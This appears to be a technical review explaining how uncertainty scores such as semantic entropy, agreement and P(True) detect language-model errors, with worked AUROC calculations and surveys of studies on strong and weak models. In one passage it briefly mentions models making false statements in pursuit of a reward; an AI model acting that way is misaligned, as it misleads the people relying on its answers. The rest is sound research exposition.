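# Uncertainty scores as error detectors for very strong and very weak language models

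## What an uncertainty score is and how its power is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People now use these models to answer questions in medicine, finance and many other fields, where a false answer can read as fluently as a true one. Having a person check every answer costs too much at this scale, so researchers have developed uncertainty scores to help detect errors. An uncertainty score is a number computed from the model's behaviour, without access to the correct answer, that should be higher when the output is wrong. The operator of a system can set a threshold and send every output that scores above it to a human reviewer, or have the system decline to answer.

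Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, implemented nearly thirty uncertainty scores and sorted them first by the access to the model they need. White-box scores need the model's internal numbers, such as the probabilities it assigns to words. Black-box scores need only the text it produces, which is often all that companies selling access to a model provide.

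### Sampling and the scores built on it

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the logits into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to them. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, the probability of that token is

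pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

As the temperature T approaches zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, so the same question produces the same text. At T = 1, the model samples from its unaltered probabilities. At any temperature above zero, the same question can produce different answers, and a handful of them lets someone without access to the model's probabilities roughly estimate how they are distributed.

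*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) found that higher temperatures made answers to trivia questions more varied but less accurate, and that its score picked out errors best at an intermediate temperature of 0.5. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) drew ten answers per question at temperature 1 and found the method fairly insensitive to these choices. They also generated one answer at temperature 0.1, which they treated as the model's best answer. They checked only that answer for correctness and used the other ten to judge how far to trust it.

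The simplest score computed from a set of samples is agreement, the share of samples that give the most common answer. Low agreement indicates high uncertainty. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, use a similar score, the share of extra samples that exactly match the original output. Exact matching works for questions with a single short answer, such as a number, but not for answers written as sentences, because it counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers.

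Semantic entropy deals with this problem by comparing meanings. The procedure has three steps. First, the model answers the question several times. Then a second language model compares the answers in pairs and puts two of them in the same group if each entails the other, that is, if in the context of the question each logically implies the other. Finally, the procedure computes the entropy of the groups,

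SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of meaning c and the sum runs over all the meanings found. A white-box version obtains p(c) by adding up the probabilities of the answers in a group. The discrete version, which needs only text, uses the fraction of samples that fall in it, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performs about as well.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the grouping with a model that, asked for the capital of France, answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treated as three separate strings, the answers have an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33, which better reflects that the model almost always gives the same city.

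Suppose the discrete version is computed from ten sampled answers. If all ten mean the same thing, they form one group with probability 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0. If seven agree on one answer and three on another, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 nats, where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If all ten differ in meaning, each group has probability 0.1 and the entropy is ln 10 = 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples.

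| Ten samples | Agreement | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All ten alike | 1.0 | 0 |
| Seven against three | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| Seven alike, three others all different | 0.7 | 0.94 |
| All ten different | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The two middle rows show how the scores differ. Agreement depends only on the votes for the winning answer, while entropy also depends on whether the losing votes cluster or scatter. Bouchard and Chauhan rescale the entropy by dividing it by the logarithm of the number of responses and subtracting the result from 1, which gives the seven-to-three case a confidence of 0.73. This makes the score easier to read and, when the number of responses is fixed, does not change the order of the outputs.

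The score depends on grouping answers correctly by meaning, and the grouping is imperfect. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand and found that their automatic comparison correctly judged whether answers meant the same thing in 92.7 percent of cases on one dataset and 95.5 percent on another. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1 October 1998" in two samples and "1998" in a third. The procedure counted these as two different meanings and raised a false alarm.

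### Scores that do not compare samples

Sequence probability is the probability that the model assigns to the exact text it produced. It is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each conditional on those before it, and the matching uncertainty score is 1 minus that product. The score takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes these probabilities anyway, and Vashurin and colleagues report that scores of this family often perform about as well as ones that need far more computation. However, sequence probability falls as an answer gets longer. Five tokens at probability 0.9 each give 0.59, and twenty give 0.12, even though each token is just as probable. Many researchers therefore average the log-probabilities over the tokens, a correction that has had some empirical success but has little theory behind it. Both versions still have the paraphrase problem, because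 a model can divide its probability among several wordings of one fact.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, took another approach. They had a model propose an answer, asked it whether that answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it assigned to "True". They call this probability P(True), and 1 minus P(True) can serve as the uncertainty score. The method worked better when they first showed the model many of its own sampled answers. This stronger version also needs sampling, but it does not directly measure disagreement among the samples.

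Stated confidence is a more direct score that works on any chatbot, because the prompt simply asks the model to write down how sure it is. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tried asking for a percentage alongside the answer, asking for one in a second round of dialogue, and offering a menu of phrases from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", which were converted into probabilities using a survey of 123 people.

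A trained probe is a small classifier that takes the model's hidden states, its internal activations as it processes text, and predicts whether its answer will be right. Kadavath and colleagues trained one to estimate, before the model produces any answer, the probability that it can answer a question. Farquhar and colleagues fitted a simpler one, a logistic regression on the final hidden state. Training a probe requires questions with known correct answers. Once trained, the probe can score new questions without them, but it learns the patterns of its training questions, and in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues it performed worse when the new questions came from a different dataset.

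These scores also differ greatly in how much computation they need. A score based on ten samples requires ten full generations per question. In *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026) order the methods by how much text the model must produce first: several complete answers, one complete answer, the opening of an answer, or nothing beyond the prompt. They find that the opening is often enough.

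### Counting pairs: the AUROC

To measure how well a score works, researchers need outputs already marked right or wrong. The grader is the procedure used to mark them. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each answer with a reference answer. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as right if its wording overlapped with the reference by more than a fixed amount.

The usual measure of how well an uncertainty score detects errors is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of wrong outputs that a detector catches against the share of right outputs that it flags by mistake, as the threshold for flagging varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A score that perfectly separates wrong outputs from right ones has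 an AUROC of 1, and one that carries no information has an AUROC of 0.5.

Suppose a model answers six questions, two wrongly and four correctly, and that the semantic entropies are as follows.

| Question | Grade | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 2.30 |
| B | wrong | 0.33 |
| C | right | 0 |
| D | right | 0 |
| E | right | 0.33 |
| F | right | 0.61 |

Two wrong outputs and four right ones make eight pairs of one wrong and one right output. A pair earns 1 point if the wrong output has the higher uncertainty score and half a point if the scores are equal. The wrong output for question A has a higher score than all four right outputs, which gives 4 points. The wrong output for question B has a higher score than the outputs for C and D, the same score as E and a lower score than F, which gives 2.5 points. The AUROC is 6.5 out of 8, or 0.81.

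Now suppose the model answers 400 questions correctly instead of four, with entropies in the same proportions: 200 at zero, 100 at 0.33 and 100 at 0.61. The two wrong outputs are unchanged. A contributes 400 points and B contributes 250, so the AUROC is 650 out of 800 pairs, or 0.81 again. The error rate has fallen from a third to half a percent, but the AUROC is the same because every pair contains one wrong and one right output, however many of each there are. The share of flagged outputs that are wrong does depend on the error rate. The AUROC stays the same as long as the scores of the right outputs and those of the wrong outputs each keep the same distribution. A real model that improves from 67 to 99.5 percent accuracy may stop making some kinds of error but not others, which can raise or lower the AUROC.

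The AUROC depends only on how the score ranks answers, so it also differs from calibration, the match between a stated probability and the actual frequency of being right. A system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless as a detector. When Tian and colleagues replaced the share of matching samples with stated confidence for GPT-3.5 on trivia questions, calibration error fell from 0.140 to 0.068, but a measure of how much accuracy rises as the system drops its least confident answers barely changed, from 0.869 to 0.879. For the first version of Claude, the same switch again improved calibration but lowered that measure from 0.915 to 0.839.

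### What sampling scores assume

Agreement and semantic entropy rest on the assumption that a model's answers to a repeated question will vary if it lacks the knowledge to answer, and not otherwise. The idea came from an effort to raise accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning on each problem up to 40 times and took the most frequent final answer. This method, called self-consistency decoding, raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5 to 74.4 percent on a set of grade-school mathematics problems. It was based on the hypothesis that different lines of sound reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to scattered ones.

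If that is right, answers with larger majorities should be correct more often. Wang and colleagues found that agreement correlated strongly with accuracy on the same problems, and they proposed using low agreement as a sign of low confidence. They also tried weighting each vote by the length-normalised probability of its text. This gave 74.1 percent accuracy, no better than a plain count, because the model assigned nearly equal probabilities to all its solutions, so on those problems the probabilities did little to separate correct solutions from incorrect ones.

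Kuhn and colleagues applied the assumption to factual questions, drawing ten samples per question from a 30-billion-parameter model. On trivia questions, the samples had 3.89 distinct meanings on average when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. The gap was narrower on CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage, at 1.77 against 1.27. Even in this early experiment, all ten samples had the same meaning for at least 23 percent of the wrongly answered CoQA questions, since the average could not otherwise be as low as 1.77. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the trivia questions and 0.77 on CoQA.

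Farquhar and colleagues explicitly targeted only what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. They set aside errors that a model repeats because it learned them from faulty training data, false statements it makes in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. They think these have different causes from confabulations and need different remedies.

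The exclusion limits what the method is meant to detect, but their evaluation counted every wrong answer, whatever its cause. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning and 0.687 for the trained probe. They infer from this lead that confabulations were a principal category of error. That is a reasonable reading for the models they tested, which had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, but other models could make a different mixture of errors.

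The accuracy of the tested models also matters. In the experiments by Kuhn and colleagues, the model answered 50.6 percent of the trivia questions and 82.3 percent of the CoQA questions correctly, so there were many outputs of both kinds, right and wrong. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the background passages that came with some of their datasets, because with the passages the models were right too often for a meaningful study of confabulation. These choices are reasonable for establishing a method, but an operator may have a model that is right 99 times in 100, or almost never, and still want to know which outputs are the exceptions. The arithmetic of the AUROC does not rule out a useful score in either case, but it is an open question whether an uncertainty score can still tell right from wrong when nearly all the outputs are right or nearly all are wrong.

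## Working out when a score can separate right from wrong

The reason to expect uncertainty scores to fail at the extremes comes from a simple fact about sampling. Let p be the chance that a model's sampled answer to a particular question is right, and count each right sample as 1 and each wrong one as 0. The variance of these grades, which measures how much they differ from one sample to the next, is

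p(1 − p)

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the variance of its right-or-wrong grade is p(1 − p). This variance peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and falls to 0.0099 when p is 0.99 or 0.01. It is zero when p is 1 or 0, because every sample then gets the same grade. Agreement and semantic entropy detect variation between samples, so they would seem to have nothing to detect once a model is almost always right or almost always wrong.

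This reasoning has two gaps. First, the variance p(1 − p) describes grades, while agreement and semantic entropy depend on the answers themselves. A model with no chance of getting a question right can still give ten different wrong answers, in which case the grades have zero variance but the semantic entropy is at its maximum. Second, the variance describes a single question, whereas an operator looking for errors compares answers across many questions.

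### Variation within and between questions

Suppose a test has N questions and the model answers question i correctly with chance pᵢ. Let p̄ be the average of these chances, which is the model's overall accuracy. If someone picks a question at random and samples one answer, the grade has variance p̄(1 − p̄). The law of total variance, a standard result in statistics, splits it in two:

p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)²

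The first sum is the variance within questions, which arises because the model's answers to the same question vary by chance. The second is the variance between questions, which arises because some questions are harder for the model than others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses this split to work out how precisely a test measures a model's accuracy. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the version above for right-or-wrong grades.

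Agreement and semantic entropy give each question one score, whichever of its sampled answers the system outputs, so they can use only the variance between questions. A right and a wrong answer to the same question get the same score, and the pair adds only half a point to the AUROC. The score can do better than chance only on pairs of outputs from different questions. The covariance between a per-question score and the grade equals the covariance, across questions, between the score and pᵢ, so it is zero if either the score or pᵢ is the same for every question.

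Three hypothetical models, each with 99 percent accuracy and a total variance of 0.0099, show how much AUROC depends on how that variance is split. The last column gives the AUROC of an ideal per-question score, which ranks the questions exactly by pᵢ.

| Model with 99 percent accuracy | Variance within | Variance between | Ideal AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every question has pᵢ = 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.5 |
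| 98 percent of questions have pᵢ = 1, the rest 0.5 | 0.0050 | 0.0049 | 0.995 |
| 99 percent of questions have pᵢ = 1, the rest 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 1 |

The first model's errors fall on questions at random, so no per-question score can find them. The second model makes all its errors on the 2 percent of questions where it is unsure. Only about 1 percent of its right outputs come from those questions, so an ideal score makes almost no mistakes even though half of the variance lies within questions. The third model has no variance within questions, so a score could in principle separate its right and wrong outputs perfectly. The same figures hold for a model with 1 percent accuracy if right and wrong are swapped. Very high or very low accuracy makes the total variance small, but it does not determine how much of that variance lies within questions and how much lies between them.

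Real models seem to lie between these cases. Wang grouped models by accuracy, estimated pᵢ for each question from a group's combined answers and found that a beta distribution with parameters p̄ and 1 − p̄ fitted the results well. Under that distribution, half of the variance lies between questions, whatever the accuracy. The best-fitting curves differed from it systematically. Better models had more questions with chances near 0 or 1, so more of their variance lies between questions. The curves for very bad models usually had a single peak. A model that guesses uniformly among C options has a chance of 1/C on every question, so none of its variance lies between questions. A weak model whose right answers are lucky guesses comes close to this case. This suggests that a per-question score can explain a larger share of the variance for strong models than for guessing models. Pooling the answers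 of several models averages out the differences between them, so a single model's chances may be more spread out than the fitted curves.

Clinical risk scores show the same dependence on spread. *Risk prediction for individual patients* (*Risk prediction for individual patients*) is one such case.

The score's AUROC was 0.67 when patients' risks followed a bell curve, 0.83 when they were spread evenly and 0.93 when they clustered at two extremes. The 0.83 matches the theoretical value of 5/6 for a score equal to the true risk when risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

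A spread in pᵢ helps only if the score varies with it. As the temperature approaches zero, a model gives one fixed answer to each question, so every pᵢ is 0 or 1 and all the variance lies between questions. But agreement is then 1 on every question, so all pairs tie and the AUROC is 0.5. In comparisons between pairs of models on CRUXEval, a code-reasoning test, Wang found that most of the variance was between questions at temperature 0.2 and within questions at 0.8, while the total was about the same. Lowering the temperature therefore shifts variance from within questions to between them, where a per-question score could capture it, but also removes the disagreement that the score measures.

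Sequence probability and P(True) can differ between two answers to the same question, so in principle they can also separate right answers from wrong ones within a question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) argues that the usual evaluations miss this ability because they compare confidence between questions. A signal that is the same for every answer to a question can do well on such evaluations but cannot help choose among those answers.

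The gains from this second source look small so far. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of comparisons. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5 percent of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3 percent of the time. In one 8-billion-parameter model, a higher answer probability went with right answers when reasoning mode was off and with wrong answers when it was on.

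### The AUROC of the simplest detector

The variance split shows what must differ between questions, but not how well a particular detector will do. The simplest detector flags an output unless its question is unanimous, meaning every sample gives the same answer. Its AUROC depends only on a, the share of right outputs that come from unanimous questions, and s, the same share for wrong outputs. A random pair of one wrong and one right output falls into one of four groups.

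| Wrong output | Right output | Probability | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| flagged | not flagged | (1 − s)a | 1 |
| flagged | flagged | (1 − s)(1 − a) | ½ |
| not flagged | not flagged | sa | ½ |
| not flagged | flagged | s(1 − a) | 0 |

Multiplying each probability by its points and adding the results gives

AUROC = a(1 − s) + ½(1 − s)(1 − a) + ½sa = ½(1 + a − s)

Accuracy does not appear in the formula. The detector works to the extent that right outputs come from unanimous questions more often than wrong outputs do. If s is larger than a, the detector does worse than chance.

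The table below shows five invented cases. Its last column gives the highest AUROC that agreement or discrete semantic entropy could reach with the same a and s. Unlike the simple detector, these scores can rank flagged outputs against each other, but they still give all unanimous questions the same value. The AUROC would reach its maximum, 1 − s + sa/2, if every flagged wrong output ranked above every flagged right one.

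| Case | a | s | AUROC of the simple detector | Highest AUROC for a graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling model | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Strong model, unanimous errors | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Strong model, scattered errors | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Weak model, scattered answers | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Weak model, unanimous answers | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

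Suppose each strong model answers 1,000 questions and gets 990 right. For both models, the detector flags about 20 of the right outputs. It also catches eight of the ten wrong outputs if the errors are scattered, but only one or two if they are mostly unanimous. This difference comes only from whether the models' errors repeat.

The detector fails on the two weak models for opposite reasons. When a model's answers are scattered, the detector flags nearly all of them, right or wrong. When they are unanimous, it flags almost none, because the model repeats its wrong answers as consistently as its right ones. The simple detector can barely separate right answers from wrong ones when a and s are nearly equal, whatever the model's accuracy. If both are near zero, a graded score may do somewhat better. For example, a weak model might repeat its few right answers in four samples out of ten and never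 repeat its wrong ones. If both are near 1, no score that only compares answers can help, because nearly all answers, right or wrong, get the same score.

Both shares also depend on how the operator draws the samples. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error, called a unanimous error here, as one where an answer generated without randomness and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 are all wrong and all have the same meaning. A stricter or looser test would give a different s for the same model.

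Suppose each sample repeats the model's main answer with probability 0.99 when that answer is right and 0.90 when it is wrong. With five samples, the probability that they all repeat the main answer is a = 0.95 when it is right and s = 0.59 when it is wrong, which gives an AUROC of 0.68. With 25 samples, a falls to 0.78 but s falls to 0.07, and the AUROC rises to 0.85. With 100 samples, s is nearly zero, but a is only 0.37 because most questions the model gets right now have at least one sample that disagrees, and the AUROC falls back to 0.68. More sampling therefore helps this detector only up to a point, and it does not help at all with an error that the model repeats with probability 1.

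### When errors become more alike as accuracy rises

Improving a model can raise or lower s. The improvement may remove errors that the model repeats, for instance by correcting a falsehood it has learned, or it may remove scattered errors and leave the repeated ones. Althoubi tested one kind of improvement, reasoning before answering, with Qwen3, a family of openly available models. Qwen3 models can answer with or without first writing out their reasoning, using the same weights (the numbers that training sets), so differences between the two modes can't come from model size or training data. Althoubi ran the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions on five benchmarks, drawing eight samples per problem at temperature 0.6.

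The measure was a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers drawn from the same problem are identical. If a problem has n wrong samples and n₁, n₂ and so on count each distinct wrong answer, the index is

C = Σⱼ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The index is (6 + 2)/20 = 0.4 when five wrong samples split three against two, and 1 when all five are identical. Reasoning raised the average index in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the index rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller version, and the number of distinct answers fell from 522 to 339. On GPQA-Diamond, whose science questions have four options, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77. A preference for one option, such as B, could not explain the increase, because the weights and prompt were the same with and without reasoning.

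The model also became more accurate. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of problems on which it got fewer than half of its samples right fell from 0.37 to 0.14. The remaining errors therefore come from fewer and perhaps different problems, which complicates the comparison. Althoubi repeated it using only problems on which both modes produced at least two errors. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.12, close to the 0.13 without the restriction. Many of the individual confidence intervals include zero, so the evidence for a general pattern is stronger than the evidence for any single figure.

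The collision index is related to s but differs from it because it is calculated only from wrong samples. It can equal 1 even when the model also gave some right answers, so that the problem is not unanimous. Still, s should rise if wrong answers coincide more often and fewer right ones are mixed in with them. More accurate models probably also have a higher a, because all their samples agree on the right answer more often. Whether detection improves depends on which share rises faster. If the middling model in the table above improved until a was 0.98, its AUROC would rise from 0.80 to 0.89 if s only reached 0.20, and fall to 0.57 if s reached 0.85.

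### The mutual information bound

A more general argument applies to any score, including those that do not compare samples. It uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much learning an output's score reduces uncertainty about whether the output is right. It is zero when the score and correctness are unrelated. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, proved that

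|AUROC − ½| ≤ √( I / (2p̄(1 − p̄)) )

where p̄ is again the overall accuracy. If a score carries little information about correctness, its AUROC must be close to chance. At 50 percent accuracy, for example, a score with 0.01 nats of information can be at most 0.14 away from one half, so its AUROC cannot exceed 0.64.

The proof first compares the score distributions of right and wrong outputs. Let δ be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of scores. The AUROC is at most δ away from one half. The proof then uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that relates total variation distance to information, to show that I is at least 2p̄(1 − p̄)δ². Rearranging this limits δ and therefore the AUROC.

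Srey and colleagues assume a continuous score, which rules out ties, but the result also covers scores that can tie, such as agreement. Adding a tiny random number to each score breaks the ties and cannot add information about correctness. It also leaves the AUROC unchanged, as long as ties count half.

The bound might seem to prove that scores fail at the extremes. Mutual information cannot exceed the uncertainty about correctness that existed before anyone saw the score, and a model that is nearly always right leaves little uncertainty. At 99 percent accuracy the maximum is

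−(0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01) = 0.056 nats

compared with 0.693 nats at 50 percent. But the denominator of the bound shrinks too, from 0.5 to 0.0198, and it shrinks faster. With I at its maximum of 0.056, the bound is √(0.056/0.0198) = 1.68. Since the AUROC is never more than 0.5 from one half, a bound of 1.68 excludes nothing.

| Accuracy | Largest possible I (nats) | Bound at that I | I below which the bound excludes anything (nats) |
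|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.693 | 1.18 | 0.125 |
| 90 percent | 0.325 | 1.34 | 0.045 |
| 99 percent | 0.056 | 1.68 | 0.0050 |
| 99.9 percent | 0.0079 | 1.99 | 0.0005 |

The figures are the same for accuracies of 10, 1 and 0.1 percent. As accuracy approaches 0 or 100 percent, the bound at maximum information gets looser. A small I is evidence of a poor score only when it is small relative to p̄(1 − p̄).

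The two strong models from the earlier table, again at 99 percent accuracy, illustrate the bound. When errors are scattered, the simple detector carries 0.025 nats of information about correctness. The bound is 1.12, which rules out no AUROC value, and the actual AUROC is 0.89. When errors are mostly unanimous, the detector carries only 0.0018 nats. The bound is 0.30, so the AUROC cannot exceed 0.80, and its actual value is 0.57.

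Part of the gap arises because the first step of the proof is looser than necessary. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), a study of how well detectors can distinguish machine writing from human writing, uses an upper bound of ½ + δ − δ²/2, which never exceeds 1. This lowers the bound for the model with unanimous errors from 0.80 to 0.75, but still allows a perfect AUROC for the model with scattered errors.

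A second proof by Srey and colleagues shows that a score can fail completely in the middle of the accuracy range. Their hypothetical model is equally likely to give one right or one wrong response to each question. The two responses diverge at a single choice of token, and every other token is certain given what came before. The entropy of the model's token probabilities is identical along both responses, so a score based on it cannot separate them. The AUROC is therefore 0.5, even though the model is right half the time and p(1 − p) is at its largest. The construction proves only that such a model could exist, but it shows that high variation in grades does not guarantee a useful score.

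Their experiments also show that scores can differ widely in how well they detect errors, even when accuracy is held fixed. They tested ten scores on five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure people and things, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.95 and semantic entropy 0.49. For Qwen-3-4B on the same dataset, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.84 and semantic entropy 0.37. Semantic entropy did much worse here than the average of 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported, and differences in models or implementation may explain part of that. But each comparison used the same model and questions, so the model's accuracy cannot explain the gap between the two scores.

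## Testing the score on a strong model

A strong model gives nearly all its right answers unanimously, so the simple detector's AUROC, ½(1 + a − s), depends mainly on s, the share of wrong outputs that are unanimous. If most of the model's errors repeat in every sample, agreement and semantic entropy will miss them. Researchers have looked for such errors in models from 1 billion parameters up to commercial systems that answer 97 percent of law school admission questions correctly. Their results differ, partly because some tested models that were consistent but not accurate.

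### Repeated errors in larger models

*Too Consistent to Detect* counted unanimous errors in nine models from two families, Qwen2.5 with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 1 to 70 billion. The models answered trivia questions and questions from SciQ, a science dataset. The experimenters drew 15 extra samples only for questions the model had answered wrongly. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many unanimous errors or slightly more. Unanimous errors therefore made up a larger share of their errors, so s was higher.

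Some of these errors may come from the datasets. If the reference answer to a question is wrong and a model gives the correct answer in every sample, the grader will count a unanimous error. Better models would not remove such cases. A human who checked 300 grades disagreed with only one. This suggests that the grader was reliable, but it does not show how many reference answers were wrong.

The experimenters then built two test sets for each of four models. The errors in one set were all unanimous, and those in the other all varied. The two sets had equal numbers of errors, with the same number of right answers alongside them. Semantic entropy had the following AUROCs.

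| Model | Questions | Unanimous errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SciQ | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | trivia | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SciQ | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | trivia | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | SciQ | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | trivia | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 12B | SciQ | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 12B | trivia | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The AUROCs for unanimous errors are low almost entirely because of how the experimenters selected those errors. If every wrong output comes from a unanimous question, each has a discrete semantic entropy of zero, the lowest possible value, so it can tie with a right output but never score higher. With s = 1, the AUROC is a/2, which cannot exceed 0.5. An AUROC of 0.46 would mean only that about 92 percent of the right answers were unanimous too. Two of the measured values are slightly above 0.5, perhaps because the entropy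 calculation used ten samples while the definition of a unanimous error used 15.

An operator faces a mixture of both kinds of error. Since the AUROC is an average over wrong outputs, the value for the mixture is approximately

AUROC = s × AUROC(unanimous errors) + (1 − s) × AUROC(other errors)

For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, this gives 0.80 if a fifth of the errors are unanimous, 0.67 if half are, and 0.54 if four fifths are. Semantic entropy would therefore detect errors much better in a model with 100 unanimous errors and 400 others than in a larger model with 100 of each, even if it worked equally well on each kind of error in both models. The measured trend with size is consistent with this, but the models in the study were not close to perfect, and sampling at a temperature of 0.5 makes unanimity more common than sampling at 1.

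Scores that do not compare samples have no such built-in limit, so their results on unanimous errors are a better measure of how hard these errors are to detect. The average log-probability of the tokens had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.63. P(True) ranged from 0.53 to 0.75, which was 0.09 to 0.15 lower than on the other errors. A probe of the model's hidden states did best, at 0.75 to 0.86 when trained on questions from the same dataset. Unanimous errors are therefore harder to detect with every type of score tested, but the model still contains some signal of an error when its samples all agree.

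### High agreement without high accuracy

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) gives a widely applicable warning about agreement. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants ran three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA-Diamond and on AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. They drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1, or 265,000 in total. Several participants ran the same questions with their own prompts, so Ding could check whether errors recurred when the wording changed.

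The largest model, GPT-4.1, had agreement of at least 0.8 on 77 percent of the GPQA entries, where an entry is one participant's set of samples for one question. Its most common answer was wrong in 48 percent of these high-agreement entries (95 percent confidence interval, 40 to 56 percent).

However, GPT-4.1 was not strong on this task. Its majority answer was right 48 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions. Mini reached an agreement of 0.8 on only 62 percent of entries and was wrong on 36 percent of those. The larger model was more consistent but not more accurate, so an operator can learn little from the comparison about how the score performs when accuracy approaches 100 percent.

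Ding reports rank correlations instead of AUROCs, but one can be converted into a limit on the other. If ρ is the Spearman correlation between agreement and correctness, and m is the share of majority answers that are right, then for a positive correlation

AUROC ≤ ½ + ρ / √(12m(1 − m))

The AUROC equals this upper bound when no two entries have the same agreement, and ties lower it. The correlation on GPQA was 0.20 for GPT-4.1 and 0.35 for mini, so their AUROCs were at most 0.62 and 0.70. Flagging every entry with agreement below 0.8 would give an AUROC of about 0.56 for GPT-4.1 and 0.65 for mini. GPT-4.1's agreement carried very little information about its errors.

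Many of the errors recurred across participants. On 28 percent of the GPQA questions that participants gave to GPT-4.1, every participant found an agreement of at least 0.8 with no more than 30 percent of samples correct. Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same across orders on only 56 percent of them, and mini's on 35 percent. If a model tends to choose the third option, its samples can all give the same letter even when a different order would change the content of its answer. Sampling with only one order cannot detect this.

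The participants had not recorded which model versions they used, so Ding repeated the comparison with fixed versions, using 48 questions and 20 samples each. Average agreement was again higher for GPT-4.1, at 0.89 against 0.82, and both models were right on 48 percent of questions. The difference in correlation was not statistically significant in this smaller test.

Ding also tested three Anthropic models, drawing ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7, the largest, had an agreement of at least 0.8 on 88 percent of questions and was wrong on 36 percent of those. Flagging the questions with lower agreement as likely errors would give an AUROC of about 0.61. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more accurate (63 percent against 58 percent), and its agreement correlated much more strongly with correctness (0.74 against 0.44). These results are tentative because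 Ding could not control the sampling temperature or confirm that the samples were independent. Opus's accuracy is also surprisingly low, since the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 63 percent on the full GPQA-Diamond set in Althoubi's tests. The 48 questions may have been unusually hard, or the setup may have lowered the model's score.

### First answers and majority answers

Models that are right more than 97 percent of the time provide a more direct test. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, had eight models each answer 1,037 questions five times. The questions came from ten past versions of the American Law School Admission Test and had five options each. Ku compared the first of the five answers with the majority answer and reported the share of questions on which all five agreed.

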